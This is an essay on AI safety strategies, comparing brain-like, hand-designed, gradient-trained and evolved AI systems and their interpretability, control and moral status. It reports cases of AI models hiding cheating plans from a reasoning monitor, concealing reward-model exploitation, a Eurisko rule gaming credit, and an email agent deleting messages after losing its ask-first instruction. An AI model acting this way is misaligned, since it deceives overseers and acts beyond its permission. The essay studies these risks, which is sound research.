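In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes roughly sorts researchers by whether they agree with him. He counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and many others who model the brain as a learning network on his side. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind has many inborn modules, would probably disagree with him, as would people who compare the newborn cortex to a pretrained network.

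Both sides can explain why horses can walk within an hour of birth. One explanation is that evolution has pretrained the horse's learning circuits. The other, which Byrnes prefers, is that separate reflexes in the brainstem control walking while the cortex is still useless. If he is wrong, a copy of the learning part alone could inherit some of the animal's tendencies, and its builders would have to check more than the reward.

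Asterisk gives several pieces of evidence for the theory. In the mouse brain, an unusually large share of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if these regions held the detailed instructions that evolved. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain has more than one teaching signal.

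Songbirds provide the most direct support for Byrnes's theory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memory than expected, and this signal weakens when the bird sings to a mate. So a reward can depend on something the animal has learned, as the theory requires. Nobody has shown that human shame or friendship works like this, and according to Asterisk, testing the theory properly would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

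### Copying the drives or writing the reward

A faithful copy of a rat would get hungry, get frightened and compete with other rats. Small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus set off aggression, and others set off parenting. Some of these circuits change with experience. A rat becomes more aggressive as it wins more fights, which Byrnes compares to a counter going up.

If builders copy only the learning part, they avoid the rat's rivalry but also lose its parental care. Byrnes says the program will have a "reward function slot" in which its programmers can put whatever they like. A game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and it would not develop a sense of justice. He expects a brain-like AGI rewarded for points or profit to become callously indifferent to people, because nothing in its reward would make it care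 about their welfare.

Language models often behave considerately without a hypothalamus, so they seem to be a counterexample. Byrnes replies that they got nearly all their abilities by imitating human writing, which includes a lot of considerate behaviour. A system that learned by trial and error, as he expects brain-like AGI to do, would not pick up considerate behaviour this way. Developers also train language models on tasks with a reward signal, so the difference is partly one of degree. The more of their ability comes from such training, the more his warning applies to them.

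### Controlled and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes describes two ways to design the drives of an animal-style AGI. For a *controlled* AGI, the designers decide what it should want, such as to design a better solar cell without harmful side effects or to do what its supervisor asks. They then adjust its rewards and training until it wants that. For a *social-instinct* AGI, they would install something like the inborn drives behind human compassion and let the system develop its own goals, as a child does. They would rely on these drives without knowing in advance what the goals would be.

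The difficulty with the controlled version is getting the intended goal into the system. If the reward is a supervisor's approval, the system may learn to please or deceive the supervisor. Byrnes sees no principled difference between an unforeseen clever solution and an unforeseen loophole, so a system that is good at finding one will also find the other. Designers could try to build an AGI that doesn't care about future outcomes, which would remove its main reason to gather power. He thinks such an AGI would achieve very little, and that a less careful company would overtake its developer. Even a perfectly controlled system would do what its owner wanted, and some owners will want terrible things.

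The social-instinct version has a precedent in humans, whose drives produce many kind people but also some cruel ones. Byrnes would like an AGI to have our compassion and tendency to follow norms, but he is less keen on giving it our spite and desire for status. His plan, as Mineault and colleagues quote it, is to reverse-engineer the drives, "make some edits", and install the result.

The separate cell groups for aggression and parenting in rodents suggest that such edits may be possible. But Mineault and colleagues point out that scientists understand the drives behind affection and parental care much less well than hunger. These are the drives most worth copying, and this gap makes them among the hardest to copy. An edit could also have unexpected effects. For example, a drive for status may be part of why people care about their reputation, so a system without one might care less about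 being caught in a lie.

A system with good drives would also need a suitable upbringing. Children develop their morals over years among people of about their own strength, who can refuse to play with them. An AGI could have no body, thousands of copies and no equals. We can infer little from human children about how the same drives would develop in those conditions.

Both options have serious problems. A controlled AGI whose training went slightly wrong might have no concern for people, while a social-instinct AGI might care about people but still put itself first. Designers could combine the two approaches, for example by giving a supervised system some compassion in case the supervision fails.

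### What animals do well

The optimistic case for copying animals begins with how well they cope with unfamiliar situations. Mammals, birds and octopuses all adapt flexibly, and they usually explore without getting themselves killed. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by one of the researchers behind the 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, gives an example of an AI system failing to cope. An image classifier confidently labelled a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone added a little carefully chosen noise, which people can't see.

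Animals also have drives that can be satisfied. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but hardly rewarding once it has drunk enough. Mineault and colleagues contrast this with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that converts the world into paperclips because each extra one is worth as much as the last. If the reward shrank as the AI made more paperclips, it would have less reason to continue.

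Some animals also cooperate, and people do so on a huge scale, which is why many advocates of brain emulation have preferred human brains to animal ones. Mineault and colleagues list three of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasons why human emulations might be a safer route to AGI: we have long experience of understanding human minds, the copies would inherit human values, and the slow work of scanning brains would give us warning. They reply that those values would include aggression and a desire for power, and that we may not understand a mind running much faster than ours. An emulated mouse would be even less likely to have human values.

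These strengths help with different problems. Reliable perception prevents accidents where a system misunderstands what is in front of it, but it doesn't make the system care about what it sees, just as a wolf's ability to recognise sheep doesn't make it care about them.

### What the 2024 roadmap would borrow

Mineault and colleagues propose copying only the useful properties of brains. The table shows four of their proposals and what each might need.

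| What to borrow | Data or money needed |
|---|---|
| Robust vision | About 3 to 26 hours of recording, depending on the animal and visual area, to predict 80% of the predictable part of neurons' responses to images |
| Human ways of thinking, by fine-tuning AI on brain recordings | At least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds |
| Inborn rewards | Brain maps, recordings and genetic studies, mostly in flies and mice (no total estimate) |
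| A detailed copy of a whole human brain | $20–59 trillion for the wiring map at existing costs, or perhaps under $1 billion if new methods work |

For vision, they ran a test with an artificial network standing in for the brain. They trained this "teacher" to resist images altered to fool it, then trained "student" networks, some on the teacher's answers alone and others to match its internal activity as well. With the smallest set of training data, students trained on answers alone got 45% of altered images right, while those that also matched the teacher's activity got 62%. Training a student directly on altered images, the standard defence, did better, at 68%. Using both methods together added at most one percentage point.

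In a second test, they added noise to the teacher's activity, and the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Real brain recordings are very noisy. Earlier studies with recordings from mice and monkeys had reported large gains, but mostly over networks with no defence.

The case for fine-tuning models on brain scans is that brain activity might reveal how a person reached a judgement as well as what they decided. Speech models tuned on scans of people listening to stories got better at tasks that require understanding meaning. But when researchers tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions, they found no benefit, possibly because they had too little data.

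Asking people what they think is also much easier than recording their brain activity. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that many kinds of behaviour convey up to about 10 bits of information per second and that speech conveys 39. The best rates they found from brain data were about 7 bits per second with scanners and about 13 with electrodes in or on the brain. Brain data is therefore most likely to be worth collecting when people can't or won't report what they are thinking.

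Lewis and Schwab (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out how many ordinary training examples a brain recording can replace. The number depends on how noisy the recording is and how closely the brain's activity relates to the task. They conclude that brain data can make a model much more robust under some conditions, though experiments so far suggest modest improvements. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Maelle Freteault and colleagues, who improved networks for processing sound by aligning them with long brain scans of individual people.

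Models that imitate brains still have internal representations far from those of real brains, according to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025). They also need a lot of data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) estimates that a single large model of brain activity requires tens of thousands of hours of recordings. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues found only about 100,000 hours in open archives, spread over many kinds of recording.

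The gains so far are in performance and robustness, neither of which makes a system kinder. Some of the abilities on the roadmap's list could make a badly motivated system more dangerous. A machine that understands other minds can cooperate better, but it can also manipulate people. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) raises this risk for systems that model emotions and social thinking.

### From a tame animal to a powerful system

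Animals are kind only under certain conditions, so a scaled-up copy of a gentle, cooperative animal might not be gentle.

Rats will often free another rat from a trap. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that white rats did this for strangers of their own strain but not for strangers of a black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, they helped strangers of that strain as well. White rats raised from birth among black-and-white rats helped that strain and not their own. The rats learned whom to help, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise an animal-style system among people. For the same reason, a copied rat that grew up in a simulation without people might not help them at all.

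Kindness can also depend on an animal's stage of life. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but they usually care for pups after mating and living with a pregnant female. A builder who copied a caring father's brain would also copy the circuits for attacking pups.

Relative power also affects aggression. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues published records from 18 chimpanzee communities that included 152 known or suspected killings. Attackers outnumbered their victims by a median of eight to one. A chimpanzee that is peaceful among equals may therefore attack when the risk is low. People who judge an animal safe have usually seen it in a weak position, dependent on its keepers for food. An enlarged system might not stay in that position, and if it had a rat's circuits, each contest it won could make it more aggressive.

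Enlarging the learner could also change how the system satisfies a drive, even if the drive stays the same. Humans feel hunger much as other apes do, but we have learned to farm, and farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Other species lost their homes as a result, though we have no inborn hostility towards them.

Social drives could go wrong in a similar way. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. A lonely mouse can only look for another mouse, but a far more capable learner with the same drive could stop its companions from leaving, or make imitations that satisfy whatever simple cues the drive responds to. For example, a picture of a face might satisfy the drive if the superior colliculus reacts to anything shaped like a face.

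Drives that can be satisfied provide less protection than they seem to. An animal stops eating when it is full, but one that can plan ahead may keep storing food for the winter, and an intelligent planner could try to provide for many winters. Mineault and colleagues also note that the reward from food never fully disappears, because the body can store fat, and that the brain may process money in a similar way. Tests on the original animal would not reveal these problems, because a mouse can't build a farm or hold other mice captive.

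## Inspecting, predicting and correcting each kind of system

Tests can miss a dangerous goal, so developers of a powerful system need to do more than test it. They could inspect how it works, predict what it will do in new situations, repair its faults, or prove that it will never do certain things. How well they can do each of these depends on the kind of system.

| Question | Hand-designed | Gradient-trained | Evolved | Animal-style |
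|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal written? | In the program | People write the reward or error signal, but any inner goal is somewhere in the weights | People write the score or the rules of survival, but any inner goal evolves | In copied drives, or in a reward that programmers write |
| Can people read the reasoning? | Yes, step by step, though not always as a whole | In part, with special tools | Often, if it is source code; hardly at all, if it is an unfamiliar kind of network | They can record every simulated neuron but explain few of them |
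| Can they predict behaviour outside the tests? | Often its aim, though not each action | Only roughly | Least of all, if nobody chose its goals | From the living animal, until they enlarge the model |
| Can they repair a fault without a new search? | Yes, by editing the program | Sometimes, but they usually train it further | Yes for source code; otherwise they usually have to select again | Perhaps, by changing a drive or a circuit |
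| Can they prove anything about it? | That a fairly small program meets its specification | Simple properties of small networks | The same as for a trained network of the same type and size | Very little |

### The case for design

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for hand design in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He objected to neural networks because their users can't tell how they reach decisions. He argued that evolutionary search produces code that usually does what people asked for in the situations they tested, but may do something else as well. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times without losing its original goal, which leaves almost no room for error. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

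He also pointed out that faster computers reduce how much people need to understand to build an AI. Evolution is the extreme case, since it needed no understanding. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI by brute force, but not to give it good goals. He concluded that people must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of what goes wrong when people can't read a system. A bank uses a learning program to decide which mortgage applications to approve. The program never sees an applicant's race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, the bank may find it almost impossible to learn why. If it is a decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it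 penalises people who have lived in poor areas.

The example is a better argument for readable systems than for hand design. Programs usually learn decision trees from data, and a genetic algorithm can also evolve them. A tree is readable because of its form, so people could in principle evolve readable systems, as long as the system they need can take such a form.

Even a readable program can be hard to predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have listed a good move for every position. If they had tried, the program would have played no better than they did. Instead, they wrote a search for winning positions. They couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect them to lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that engineers would have to check a general intelligence similarly, by verifying what it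 is trying to do. This would be harder with an evolved system, because people would first have to find its goal, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had written its goal themselves.

### What design has not delivered

The main problem with this case is that nobody has designed a generally intelligent system by hand. In 1984, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical rules. Its staff have entered millions of rules, but Cyc is still not generally intelligent. So Yudkowsky was comparing opaque systems that people could build with a transparent one that nobody could. He now calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

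Hand-written programs also surprise their programmers. Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's, consisted of readable rules that could alter one another and earned credit for useful discoveries. One rule got a high rating by adding its name to the list of rules credited with other rules' discoveries. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because guidance software reused from an older rocket had to store a number too large for the space available.

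In both cases, though, people could find the cause. Lenat could read the rule responsible, and within seven weeks investigators had traced the rocket's failure to a particular calculation. Designed systems can still surprise people, but the surprises are much easier to explain and correct. A hand-written general intelligence might lose some of this advantage, because it could need so many rules that nobody could follow how they interact.

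### What people can read in a trained network

Researchers can now understand more of a neural network than Yudkowsky's criticism suggests. Individual units are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the units' activity using a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many match a recognisable idea, such as a city or a programming error.

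In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and then led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step. In another test, the model added two numbers by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had added them, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

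The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. In another experiment that month, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score language models, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the model's hidden aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

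Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek experiment, and his colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read a coding model's reasoning. The second model often caught explicit plans to cheat on tests. When they penalised the coding model for these plans, it learned to leave them out of its reasoning but still cheated. Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to pass his test in much the same way.

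These methods can sometimes find a bad goal, but they can't establish that a network has none, because they explain only part of what it does. They are also most useful when nobody trains the network to pass their checks.

### Would the same tools work on evolved systems?

How easily people can inspect an evolved system depends on what evolved. Tuning a language model with evolution strategies keeps its architecture, so researchers can apply the same tools, though they may need to fit the features again because the weights have moved so far. Systems such as AlphaEvolve produce source code, which people can read line by line. Such a program may be much easier to inspect than the language model that proposed its mutations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people can read the code that evolved but not the whole of the language model it runs on.

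Systems are harder to inspect when the search that produces them invents new kinds of network. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that interpretability methods have been designed for particular architectures and that people often have to analyse the results by hand. An evolved learner might have components and learning rules that nobody has seen before. They compare understanding it to neuroscience, where researchers have still not worked out how the human brain functions, and recommend developing automatic methods for unfamiliar architectures.

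Evolution can use anything that affects the score, including things a designer would not consider part of the machine. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. A few of its components had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them, so a wiring diagram alone could not explain how it worked.

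An animal-style model is easier to study than a living brain, because researchers can record every simulated neuron, switch any of them off and repeat the same moment as often as they like. But this access doesn't guarantee that they will understand how the model works. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from neuroscience on a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor while it ran three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, which could make them look specialised for that game, although each one only helped with some basic operation that the game happened to need. This mistake was easy to spot because engineers already understood the chip, but nobody has an equivalent design to check against for a mouse.

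Searchers can also try to make their results easier to understand. In 2013, Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that networks evolved with a small penalty for each connection developed separate modules, whereas those selected only for performance did not. The networks were tiny, but the result suggests that evolution doesn't have to produce tangled systems. Penalizing connections is safer than selecting candidates whose workings look harmless to an inspector, which would risk the same problem as Ofria's test.

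### Predicting, repairing and proving

A system that passes 1,000 varied tests without failing probably has a failure rate below 0.3% in similar situations, but only if experimenters didn't also use those tests to select it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 behaves well only when it recognises a test, and that this behaviour lets it leave 10% more offspring than the others. If nothing else changes, such candidates will make up more than half the population after 73 generations, and the tests won't reveal it. Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the search. But if they discard systems that fail those tests and search again until one passes, they are using those tests for selection too.

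Builders of an animal-style model can also use the living animal to predict what the model will do. If the real mouse freezes when a shadow passes overhead, the copy should too. Evolved creatures and language models have no original to compare them with. Builders lose this advantage when they enlarge the mouse model to, say, 86 billion neurons, because no living mouse has that many.

Repairs are easiest in a hand-written program, where an engineer can change a line and test the result. Developers usually correct a trained network by training it further. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature, but this may alter other behaviour that depends on it. An evolved system may need more evolution. When Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the same chip, it made more mistakes, and he restored its performance by running the search for about another hundred generations. The new version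 may have its own unexplained dependencies, though.

Copied brains are a particular problem because they did not evolve to be easy for engineers to modify. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky notes that merely changing the balance of chemicals in a human brain can cause mental illness. He compares enlarging a copied mind to scaling up a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and expects that building the aircraft would be easier. He was discussing human brains, but the comparison applies even more directly to the animal proposal. It somewhat overstates the difficulty of enlarging brains, since evolution did enlarge those of our ancestors. But evolution could discard every variant that went wrong, and someone who copied its method would be running an evolutionary search again.

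Proof offers more certainty than testing, but it works only on fairly small systems. In 2009, researchers announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some simple properties of the neural networks in a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had only 300 hidden units. Such a proof concerns the finished network, so it would work equally well on an evolved network of the same type and size.

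Someone also has to state exactly what the proof should establish. Engineers can write a precise rule about when one program may read another's memory, but nobody has a precise definition of harming people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a general intelligence would have to meet a requirement about the distant consequences of its actions, in situations its engineers never imagined. No existing method can prove that any of the four kinds of system meets such a requirement, though hand design would at least give a proof a definite starting point.

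### Control against creativity

Researchers run an open-ended search to find things they hadn't thought of, so they can't specify in advance everything it may produce. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can differ from one another. The *ideal objective* is what the researchers want, such as a beneficial general intelligence. The *explicit incentives* are what the program rewards, such as survival. The *agent incentives* are the inner goals of the resulting agents.

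In an ordinary search, researchers usually try to reward exactly what they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions might eventually produce what they want. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the researcher to the regulator of an economy. Attempts to manage natural ecologies suggest how hard such regulation is. Australia released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads failed to control it and did great damage to other wildlife.

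They illustrate the conflict with two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their results. In the other, a central agency chooses the projects and restricts what scientists can tell one another. The first society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include new weapons. The second may be so restrictive that it never invents the technology.

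Ecoffet and colleagues question whether agents should always stick to the incentives that produced them. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet people came to care about justice, art and knowledge. If we had cared only about reproduction, we would lack nearly everything we now value. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the original incentives as a disaster. But we are judging human values by human values, so they naturally look like an improvement. Agents that outgrew our incentives might come to care about things we find worthless or cruel. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether there are objective moral truths that a rational agent would discover, which philosophers dispute.

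They admit they have few firm recommendations, but propose experiments on harmless systems. One is to stop a search partway, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. Another is to have a MAP-Elites search find good solutions of certain types without ever finding one of a forbidden type. This would test whether people can steer a creative search away from dangerous solutions before it finds any.

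*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem in systems built on language models. It defines a system as open-ended if it will always go on to produce something harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, while an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting it. A safety check made today may therefore be little help in predicting what the system will produce next year.

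A system that meets their definition will be somewhat unpredictable, but not necessarily dangerous. A program that invented new chess puzzles forever could meet it without ever hurting anyone. The risk depends on what the system can affect as well as on how novel its products are. Sheth and colleagues describe a case involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their own accounts. One such agent was managing a person's email when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. It lost the instruction to ask before acting and began deleting messages. This was not an open-ended search, but it shows how a system that keeps changing its own memory can lose a safeguard.

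They propose several safeguards. People could decide which products pass to the next round. Automatic monitors that use little compute could check everything and refer doubtful cases to better monitors. Designers could keep the system in a sandbox, limit how much more complex each product may be than the last, or allow only behaviour close to what they already know to be safe. Overseers could also evolve alongside the system they watch.

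The conflict is hard to escape even with a limit on distance. A system that must stay close to a fixed set of safe behaviours can't discover anything very different. If the limit is instead measured from the last behaviour that people approved, many short steps can take the system a long way. Overseers that evolve could drive the system to evolve new ways of avoiding them, as the parasites in Avida did with their hosts. Fixed examples like those in the Red Queen Gödel Machine would help keep the overseers accurate, but someone has to supply those examples.

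Sheth and colleagues say that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must make the third worse. This seems too strong, since better interpretability tools, for instance, could make a search safer without slowing it down. The claim is more plausible as a warning about what happens when the tools stay the same and developers are in a hurry.

### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Clune described many of these dangers when he proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019. His greatest concern was that such an algorithm is meant to run away, producing more and more intelligence by itself. He expected signs of progress first but thought a sudden jump was possible. A researcher might unknowingly combine the right ingredients and find the next morning that the experiment had worked.

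He also worried that violent competition might be the fastest way to evolve intelligence. If it were, it might produce violent and deceptive agents, and some groups would have a reason to use it anyway. He expected evolved systems to be harder to understand than a machine people had built piece by piece. But he conceded that existing neural networks were already very hard to understand, and that larger ones might be so opaque that any difference no longer mattered. The interpretability results of 2025 weaken that concession, since they show that people can learn something about a large network if they have had years to develop tools for its architecture.

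Clune published the proposal because he thought that new technologies usually do more good than harm, that society should know about the risks, and that someone would pursue this path anyway if it was the fastest. He defends his work in similar terms in a later essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He hopes superintelligence will cure diseases and create abundance. Since he believes self-improving AI is inevitable, he thinks people who care about safety should help build it.

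The argument that other people would build the technology anyway is weaker than it looks, because they would also deliver most of its benefits. Clune therefore can't take full credit for the cures while treating the dangers as unavoidable. His work should be judged by whether it makes the technology safer by more than it brings the dangers forward. In 2019, he was urging the field to invest more in this path because so few people were working on it, which suggests that its arrival date was not fixed. People also sometimes hold back from things they could probably do. For example, no case of human cloning has been confirmed in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born.

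His best argument is that open-ended search can itself improve safety. Rainbow Teaming, which some of his colleagues developed, uses a MAP-Elites search to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. It keeps the most effective prompt for each combination of harm and style of attack, and developers can then train the model to resist these prompts. This is useful for finding faults in a model that gradient descent has already trained, but it doesn't yet show that anyone could control an open-ended search powerful enough to produce general intelligence.

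### Creatures that might suffer

Clune's further objection to his own proposal is that simulating the evolution of human intelligence might repeat the enormous suffering that animals experienced during it. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* defines it more narrowly as pain inside a computer simulation.

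Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if two beings function in the same way and have the same experiences, it makes no moral difference what each is made of or whether someone created it deliberately. It is wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong reason, so it would be equally wrong to hurt a program that could feel the same pain. They don't claim that a program could feel pain.

If each of the worm-like animals in Cotra's estimate lived for three weeks, a full re-run of evolution would involve about 5 × 10³⁰ lives. Even if only one in a trillion of these creatures could suffer, that would still be over 40 million times the number of people who have ever lived. A more efficient search would probably create fewer creatures, so the efficiency gains that would make the evolutionary proposal practical would also reduce the possible suffering.

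Some sceptics think that experience depends on being a living thing with a body to keep alive, so a simulated brain would not feel pain, just as a simulated storm would not make anything wet. According to integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, experience depends on a machine's physical structure rather than the program it runs, so an ordinary computer would have almost no experience, however accurately it simulated a brain.

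Clune, on the other side, thinks that if we simulated a human brain and body down to the last subatomic particle, the simulation would probably feel what the person feels. A sceptic can simply deny this. Chalmers has a more careful argument, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave exactly as before, so if experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish without the person noticing. He finds that very hard to believe. But the argument most directly supports experience in chips connected as the neurons were, and it is less clear that it covers an ordinary computer that only calculates what the neurons would do.

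A sceptic could also accept that programs could suffer in principle but deny that present ones do. The agents in Bejjani and colleagues' worlds, for instance, could not even learn. Words such as "hungry" make these programs sound more like animals than they are. The "hungry" agent in Singh and colleagues' experiment received a reward of −0.05 when it was also thirsty, but that is a poor reason to think it was in pain, because adding 0.05 to every reward would have left none negative without changing the best way for the agent to behave.

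That reply becomes less convincing as the programs improve. A search for general intelligence has to produce creatures that learn, remember and plan, and some of them would need something that functioned like pain. Nobody knows when, if ever, they would begin to feel pain, and the person running the search might not notice if they did, especially if their architectures were unfamiliar.

Animal-style models would involve far fewer creatures than evolution, but there would be more reason for concern about each one, because it would copy an animal that may well be able to suffer. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, describes conscious experience as a realistic possibility in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Current fly simulations leave out so much that they are weak candidates for consciousness.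 A successful mouse model would be a much stronger candidate because it would behave like a mouse.

The neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg suggested in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulated animal has the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Researchers might also be able to block its pain completely, which is rarely possible with a living animal. In experiments on vision or movement, that could spare both the copy and the laboratory mice it replaced from suffering. Blocking pain would be harder if the copy needed to grow up and learn. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't learn to avoid danger, and a mouse without pain might do the same.
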